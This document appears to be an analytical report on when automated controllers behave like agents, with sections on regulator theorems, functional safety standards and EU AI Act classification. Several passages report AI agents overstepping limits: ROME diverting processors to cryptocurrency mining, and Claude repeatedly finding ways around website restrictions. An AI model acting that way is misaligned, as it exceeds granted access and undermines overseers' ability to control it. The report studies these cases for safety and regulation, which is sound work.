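The comparison between BCOOLER and the language-model agents gives the weakest evidence about which design features mattered. BCOOLER never acted outside its plant, while ROME diverted processors to cryptocurrency mining and Claude found ways around restrictions on websites. But the agents also differed from BCOOLER in that they took their tasks from written instructions, worked over whole tasks and had learned from vast amounts of human text. Any of these differences could have contributed to their behavior.

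Imagining each system with one feature changed helps a little in judging which features mattered. If engineers had given BCOOLER a thirteenth setting that ran commands on a computer, its networks would still have predicted only power and plant readings, so it could not have told a useful command from a useless one. Trying commands at random would more likely have crashed something than acquired anything. A language model restricted to BCOOLER's twelve settings and limits could have wasted energy or made people uncomfortable, but it could not have mined cryptocurrency.

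The agents needed wide access to do what they did, but access alone was probably not enough. They also needed some knowledge of how to use it, and language models come with much of that knowledge. Removing access reliably prevents the actions that depend on it, as when Anthropic turned off live internet access in its evaluations, but it does not show whether the model would take those actions if access were restored.

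### What good control implies about a model

Most of the planners relied on a model. Conant and Ashby's title states that good control requires one, but their proof establishes a weaker claim.

They call a regulator successful if it makes the outcome $Z$ as predictable as possible, which means minimising its entropy,

$$H(Z)=-\sum_k p(z_k)\log p(z_k).$$

A regulator that keeps the entropy of outcomes as low as possible produces only one outcome for each state of the system. If it sometimes produced one outcome and sometimes another in the same state, it could lower the entropy by always producing whichever is more common overall. Several actions may lead to the same outcome, but the simplest such regulator always takes the same action in a given state. Its action is then a function of the system's state, which Conant and Ashby count as a model of the system. They concede that other regulators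 can do equally well without being models, though they call those unnecessarily complex.

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that the proof lets the regulator observe the system's state directly. A device that merely copied its input would therefore qualify as a model. One reader of Wentworth's post adds that an outcome can be very predictable without being good, as when a regulator does nothing and lets the streets fill with rubbish every time. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

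In Wentworth's repair of the good regulator theorem, the regulator receives some data, keeps only a summary, and is later given one of many possible jobs. If the jobs are varied enough and the summary contains nothing superfluous, the summary must encode the probability of each system state given the data. A thermostat never meets the condition on variety because it has only one job, but a language-model agent that gets a new task every hour comes closer.

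Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, keep the broad claim that a good regulator has a model, but use a weaker definition of "model". They count a controller as a good regulator if there are starting conditions from which it and its environment never leave the acceptable range. They prove that an observer can always interpret such a controller as having beliefs about its environment that stay consistent as new readings arrive. These beliefs may be trivial. For example, a doorstop can be interpreted as having a single, unchanging belief that conditions are acceptable and will remain so.

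The gas regulators in Lawrence also qualify as having a model, for the years they held the pressure. An observer could attribute to them the belief that their reading came from the live main. That belief became false when the crew cut the bypass. The theorem guarantees nothing outside the environment it assumes, so having a model in this sense is not evidence of foresight.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider a program that is told which change has occurred in its surroundings and chooses well after many different changes. They prove that its choices alone contain enough information to reconstruct a causal model, which specifies which variables affect which others and with what probabilities.

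A small example shows how the reconstruction works. A program bets on whether a pump will fail, and it wants to be right. An experimenter forces a failure with probability $q$ and otherwise leaves the pump alone, in which case it fails with unknown probability $p$. The program should switch its bet to "fail" when

$$q+(1-q)\,p=\tfrac12.$$

If the program switches at $q=0.375$, then $p$ must be 0.2. Richens and Everitt use many mixtures of interventions to recover a whole network of causes this way. If the program's choices fall slightly short of optimal, the recovered model is approximate, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall.

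The proof covers only decisions that don't alter the environment in which they succeed or fail, such as a bet or a diagnosis. That excludes ordinary feedback control, where the action changes the temperature or pressure. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such cases. Even then, it would show that wide adaptability requires causal knowledge, not that causal knowledge gives a program goals or makes it seek resources.

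### The claim that learning is what matters

Whether a controller used a learned model did not separate the cases, even though engineers can't read a neural network as they read a formula. The price-moving battery, the clearest case of manipulation, used rules that researchers had written by hand. In Indiana, the controller that refitted its model every night behaved much like the one that kept its fitted model. BCOOLER learned every day but still acted only within its plant.

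Even adaptation does not require a model fitted to past data. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that is uncertain which version of its environment it is in and updates that belief as it acts. Return to the room whose heater somebody has altered to cool. Suppose engineers list both possibilities in advance and give the altered unit a 5% chance. The program switches the unit on, expecting 20 °C if it heats and 16 °C if it cools, and measures about 16 °C. If such a reading has a probability of one in a thousand with a heater and one in two with a cooler, the belief that the unit cools rises to

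$$\frac{0.05\times0.5}{0.05\times0.5+0.95\times0.001}\approx0.96.$$

The program then switches the unit off. By the test Kenton and colleagues propose, the program adapts to this change as an agent would, but it would fail if somebody made a change not on the list.

Learning matters in a different way, because it makes a system's behaviour harder to anticipate. Nobody intended the Indiana controller to treat sunshine as cooling, and operators at Yokkaichi could not tell whether unfamiliar valve movements were safe. ROME's developers did not expect it to mine cryptocurrency. Learning seems to have less effect on whether a problem exists than on how early people can find it.

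### The claim that there is one threshold

The features that would define a single threshold between controllers and agents rank the cases differently. The Indiana controllers have a longer horizon than the price-moving battery, but the battery more readily causes an imbalance for profit. BCOOLER has more settings than either, but its horizon is only as long as the battery's. These differences make it hard to set a single threshold, which would be useful to engineers and regulators because they could treat everything below it as a device.

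Some situations have a sharp threshold in the discount factor. The cooling planner starts to store when its hourly discount factor passes 0.31, and the learner in Krueger and colleagues' game has a reason to cooperate above 0.5. These thresholds depend on the prices and rewards involved, so a different tariff would move the planner's. In the corridor example, the share of goals that favour keeping options open is a half at one extreme of discounting and two-thirds at the other.

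The best candidate for a general threshold is the point where a system can run arbitrary code or obtain new permissions, since the most open-ended behaviour in the table all occurs past that point. But agents past it are not equally dangerous, since one may have a locked-down account and another an administrator's password.

### The claim that harm tracks agency

The gas regulators are the clearest evidence that a system need not be agent-like to cause serious harm. They were among the simplest devices in the table, yet their response to a lost reading led to a fatal explosion. The equally simple relays in Iberia contributed to a blackout across two countries. The price-moving battery is much more like an agent, but its harm has only been calculated, not observed. Anthropic reports that Claude's workarounds on real websites had minimal impact.

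The amount of harm in these cases mostly reflects the equipment and how far a fault could spread. It doesn't show that simple devices are more dangerous, because they are far more common and people have connected them to gas mains and power stations for decades. NiSource alone had 2,072 low-pressure regulator runs, whereas the published trials of BCOOLER covered two sites. Nobody has put a language-model agent in sole charge of a gas network, so the table can't show what would happen if somebody did.

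A narrower claim still holds, which is that agency could make harm harder to stop when the equipment is the same. The regulators in Lawrence did not resist the technician who turned them down, whereas Claude often looked for a way around a restriction. A controller that ran a gas main and was as persistent as Claude would be worse than either, because closing one valve might not end the accident.

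### How far the evidence reaches

The table's 14 cases were chosen because enough information about them had been published. Four are learned controllers in buildings or plants: the one in Indiana, BCOOLER, the Chinese server-room program and the Yokkaichi column. None is known to have gathered resources outside its permitted channels. The four are not a random sample, and even if they were, they would be too few to show that such behavior is rare. If 53% of such controllers did this, a random sample of four would still include none of them about one time in twenty, since $0.47^4\approx0.05$.

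Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies that built, sold or used them. Public investigators step in after explosions and blackouts, so they are more likely to examine old, simple devices that have visibly harmed people than a new controller that raises someone else's electricity bill unnoticed.

Some relevant events may be recorded under other names. The safety board attributed the Massachusetts explosions to weak engineering management, Amazon attributed its interruption to misconfigured access controls, and ROME's mining first appeared as a burst of firewall violations. If a controller overfilled a tank every night because a fuller tank helped it the next day, the plant's log would probably record a high-level alarm, and a search of maintenance records for "resource seeking" would miss it.

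Limits on action can prevent harm, but they can also hide a system's tendencies. Krueger and colleagues distinguish an absent incentive from one that is present but hidden from the learner. BCOOLER's clean record fits either case. It also fits a third, in which BCOOLER would have exploited an opportunity if its twelve settings had offered one. Its design makes this third case unlikely, but nobody could draw the same conclusion from the design of a language-model agent under equally strict limits.

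## How laws and safety standards draw the line

Lawmakers and standards bodies also have to decide which controllers their rules cover. The main schemes use different criteria, and none of them measures goal-directedness. The European Union's AI Act starts with the technique the software uses, while engineering standards for protective equipment start with the harm a failure could cause. Guidance from the American agency CISA and its partners covers almost any AI in an industrial plant. The same machine can therefore be covered by one scheme but not another.

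### What counts as an AI system in European law

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, published in February 2025 and finalized that July, explain each part of this definition.

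The autonomy requirement excludes very little, since it demands only some independence from human involvement, which a thermostat has. Adaptiveness is optional, so a neural network with frozen weights can be an AI system under the Act, although it would not be an agent on Kenton and colleagues' test. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends mostly on whether it performs inference. The Commission counts machine learning, including reinforcement learning, and methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded. It excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people.

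The guidelines also exclude some systems that infer in a narrow way. These include programs that speed up or approximate well-established optimisation methods, including machine learning that estimates parameters for an established physics model. Long use of a method is a sign that it belongs in this group. The guidelines also exclude basic data processing, simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average, and classical heuristics. The Commission's example of a classical heuristic is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions with a predefined formula. Some safety researchers treat internal search as the mark of an optimiser, so they would count that program as one.

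Predictive controllers are hard to classify. The same guidelines list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI, and a predictive controller searches for the cheapest plan. But the controller in the Indiana house used an engineering equation with fitted numbers, which resembles the physics example that the guidelines exclude. A lawyer could still argue either side, because that exclusion concerns faster computation and the controller's optimiser decided when the heating ran. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised the guidelines as unclear in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

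### Safety components in energy and water supply

The EU AI Act sets no requirements for most AI systems. Its more demanding requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. Software used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

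The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) classify software mainly by its purpose. Infrastructure software must directly protect people or property from physical harm to count as high-risk, which excludes programs meant to improve efficiency or reduce costs. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm. The rule applies only if a national government has designated the operator as a critical entity, so identical software could be high-risk at one gas company and not at another. Elsewhere the draft also considers the effects of failure. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes an example in which software that controls combustion in a gas appliance counts as a safety component because its failure could produce carbon monoxide.

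The European Commission's examples don't always clearly distinguish high-risk AI from other AI. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies AI that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check.

These duties have been delayed until 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The delay was partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one, on quality management, had appeared. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that machinery takes a separate route, in which the Commission must write the relevant requirements into the EU's machinery law. Final guidelines on high-risk systems are due by the end of 2026, according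 to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

Systems already in use by December 2027 stay exempt unless their design changes significantly (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026), though public authorities must comply by August 2030. If retraining doesn't count as a design change, a controller like BCOOLER, which retrained every day, could keep its exemption even if its behaviour changed a great deal.

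### Integrity levels for protective equipment

Functional safety is the part of engineering concerned with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm, such as a shut-off valve on a pressure vessel. Its basic standard is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. Engineers estimate how often a hazard would occur without the protection and how often they could tolerate it. If a vessel would burst once in 10 years and the tolerable rate is once in 2,000, the protection may fail at most one time in 200 when needed. The standard groups such targets into safety integrity levels (SILs):

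| Level | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

The vessel needs SIL 2. For a single valve, the average chance of failure is roughly

$$\mathrm{PFD}\approx\frac{\lambda T}{2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the rate of dangerous failures that nobody notices and $T$ is the time between tests. A valve with one such failure per 100 years, tested yearly, has a chance of 0.005 and just meets the target. If staff test it only every four years, the chance rises to 0.02.

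This arithmetic suits parts that wear out. Software fails because of design mistakes, so the standard instead prescribes how to develop it, with stricter methods at higher levels. Developers write down what the program must do, trace each requirement to a piece of code, and review and test that code. They can't trace a requirement such as "close the valve above 10 bar" to a line of code in a neural network, because its weights produce that behaviour together, perhaps with exceptions nobody has found. The 2010 edition advised against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

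Testing alone is a poor way to show that a neural network is reliable in emergencies. To be 95% confident that a network fails in fewer than one in 200 emergencies, a tester needs about 600 representative emergencies without a failure, since $0.995^{600}\approx0.05$. A plant may not have 600 emergencies in its lifetime. A simulator can supply them, but any errors in the simulator then affect the evidence. If the network is retrained every night, the count also has to restart each time.

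### A simple system that can overrule the learned one

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI by how it is used and by how well existing methods can assure its safety. The uses range from AI that makes decisions within a safety function to AI kept so separate that it cannot affect one. Existing safety standards are enough for some AI, some needs additional methods, and for the rest no known methods suffice. The report is advisory, but its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the advice into requirements.

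Among other measures, the report proposes putting a simpler, conventional supervisor program around the learned controller. The learned controller picks an action, and the supervisor limits it to a safe range or switches to a fallback. Engineers can then develop the supervisor to the required integrity level without proving much about the learned controller. BCOOLER's handover to the old sequence of operations worked similarly, although its limits mostly protected comfort and machinery.

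The quality of the learned controller still matters. In the vessel example, the ordinary controls let the pressure reach its limit once in 10 years. If a learned controller runs closer to the limit and lets the pressure reach it once a year, the vessel with the same valve would burst once in 200 years instead of once in 2,000. Under IEC 61508, designers must also assume that a controller, whether a PID loop or a neural network, will fail dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless they developed it as a safety system.

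The supervisor must also be independent. If the valves above failed independently of each other, two of them would both be out of action about one time in 30,000. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause that disables both, the figure is roughly one in 1,900, and nearly all of that comes from the shared cause. The backup regulator in Lawrence failed through a shared cause.

A supervisor can stop only what its designers described. Listing what to stop was already difficult for BCOOLER's cooling plant, and the list would be much longer for a language-model agent that can run code.

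### Guidance for operators and rules for grids

The December 2025 principles from CISA and ASD's ACSC define AI much more broadly than the Commission does. They count ladder logic, the rule-based programming long used in industrial controllers, as a form of AI without machine learning. They focus on machine learning, language models and AI agents, but operators may also apply the principles to simpler automation. The risks they list include models that become less accurate as a process changes, false alarms that distract operators, and staff who lose the skill to run equipment by hand.

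The guidance accepts that some local controllers run small pre-trained models, including for keeping equipment in a known safe state, but says language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions. In SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, Marcus Fowler of the security company Darktrace Federal attributes this caution to language models' unpredictability and limited explainability. The guidance notes that engineers usually build randomness into these models, so the same input can produce different outputs. This is a serious defect in a safety function because passing a test once may not predict the next result.

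The guidance is voluntary, while NERC's reliability standards are mandatory for the North American grid. Those standards mostly apply regardless of the technique used. For example, the cybersecurity standards cover a computer if its failure or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid depends on. NERC also requires owners of batteries, wind plants and solar plants to register if a site has a capacity of at least 20 megavolt-amperes (roughly 20 MW) and connects at 60 kV or more.

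### Four systems under each scheme

| System | AI under the EU Act | High-risk under the EU Act | Functional safety | CISA guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | Ordinary control; a separate cut-out protects the boiler | Optional, and only in a plant |
| Predictive building controller | Disputed | Very unlikely | Ordinary control | Optional, and only in a plant |
| Learned cooling controller | Yes | Usually no | Ordinary control under independent limits | Yes, at critical infrastructure |
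| Trading battery | Depends on its software | Probably no | Covers the battery's own hazards, such as fire | Depends on its software |

The functional safety column hardly changes across the four systems, because the standard separates control from protection and all four are control systems. The EU's first test does separate them, since a thermostat follows a rule that people wrote, while BCOOLER learned its forecasts from data. The second test gives both the same result because neither is meant to protect anyone.

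The learned cooling controller could still be classified as high-risk in some places. The Commission's draft covers data centres and district cooling if the operator is a designated critical entity. A cooling failure there might endanger people, or at least overheat the servers. Damage to servers would count as endangering property under the new definition of a safety component, but the exception for dangerous optimisers mentions only health and safety. A working backup would also make a high-risk classification less likely.

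Whether the battery's software counts as an AI system depends on how it works, even if the battery behaves the same way. A program with two price thresholds follows rules set by humans, so it falls outside the definition. The classification of the price-moving optimiser is as disputable as that of the predictive building controller. If the owner adds a neural network to forecast prices, the battery's software becomes an AI system, but probably not a high-risk one. The Commission's closest example is AI that forecasts grid imbalances for 15-minute periods. The Commission acknowledges that errors in these forecasts could mislead traders and "can affect grid stability", but finds no direct link between the system and the potential harm.

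The grid rules would also miss many batteries, in this case because each one is too small. If the Netherlands used NERC's registration threshold, a hundred 10 MW batteries could together produce a 1 GW swing without any of them having to register. A hazard analysis of one battery would not reveal the danger either, because it comes from the batteries acting together. EU law prohibits manipulation of wholesale energy markets by any method, so a regulator might be able to act against a battery that moved the price on purpose. But the prohibition would not cover traders who all acted the same way, each thinking they were helping.

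### Regulating by technique or by effect

The best reason to regulate by technique is that learned software has problems of its own. It can drift, and engineers can't review it line by line, so duties to keep records, check the training data and test for changes make sense for a neural network but not for a thermostat. These duties also apply before anything has gone wrong, which matters most for language-model agents because nobody can list in advance all the effects a rule should forbid.

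A technique is easy to relabel. Specialists already disagree about what to call Google's data-centre controller, and a company with a legal reason to prefer one name would probably choose it. If long use counts as a sign that a technique is not AI, a technique could also fall outside the definition as it ages, even if it is no safer than before.

Regulating by effect fits the cases better, because the pressure regulators in Lawrence, the relays in Spain and the simulated two-threshold batteries in Belgium would all be outside the EU's definition of AI. A limit on pressure or on the speed of a power change applies whatever the software is, even after the owner replaces it. For equipment with a closed list of actions, regulating by effect seems the better starting point, with extra duties for learned software whose failure could hurt someone.

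Effects can be hard to trace to a particular machine, though. The Dutch proposal to limit how fast units change their output ran into this problem because it depended on why each unit's output was changing. A limit on every large unit, whatever the reason for the change, would be easier to enforce, but it would also slow batteries when the grid needs their speed.
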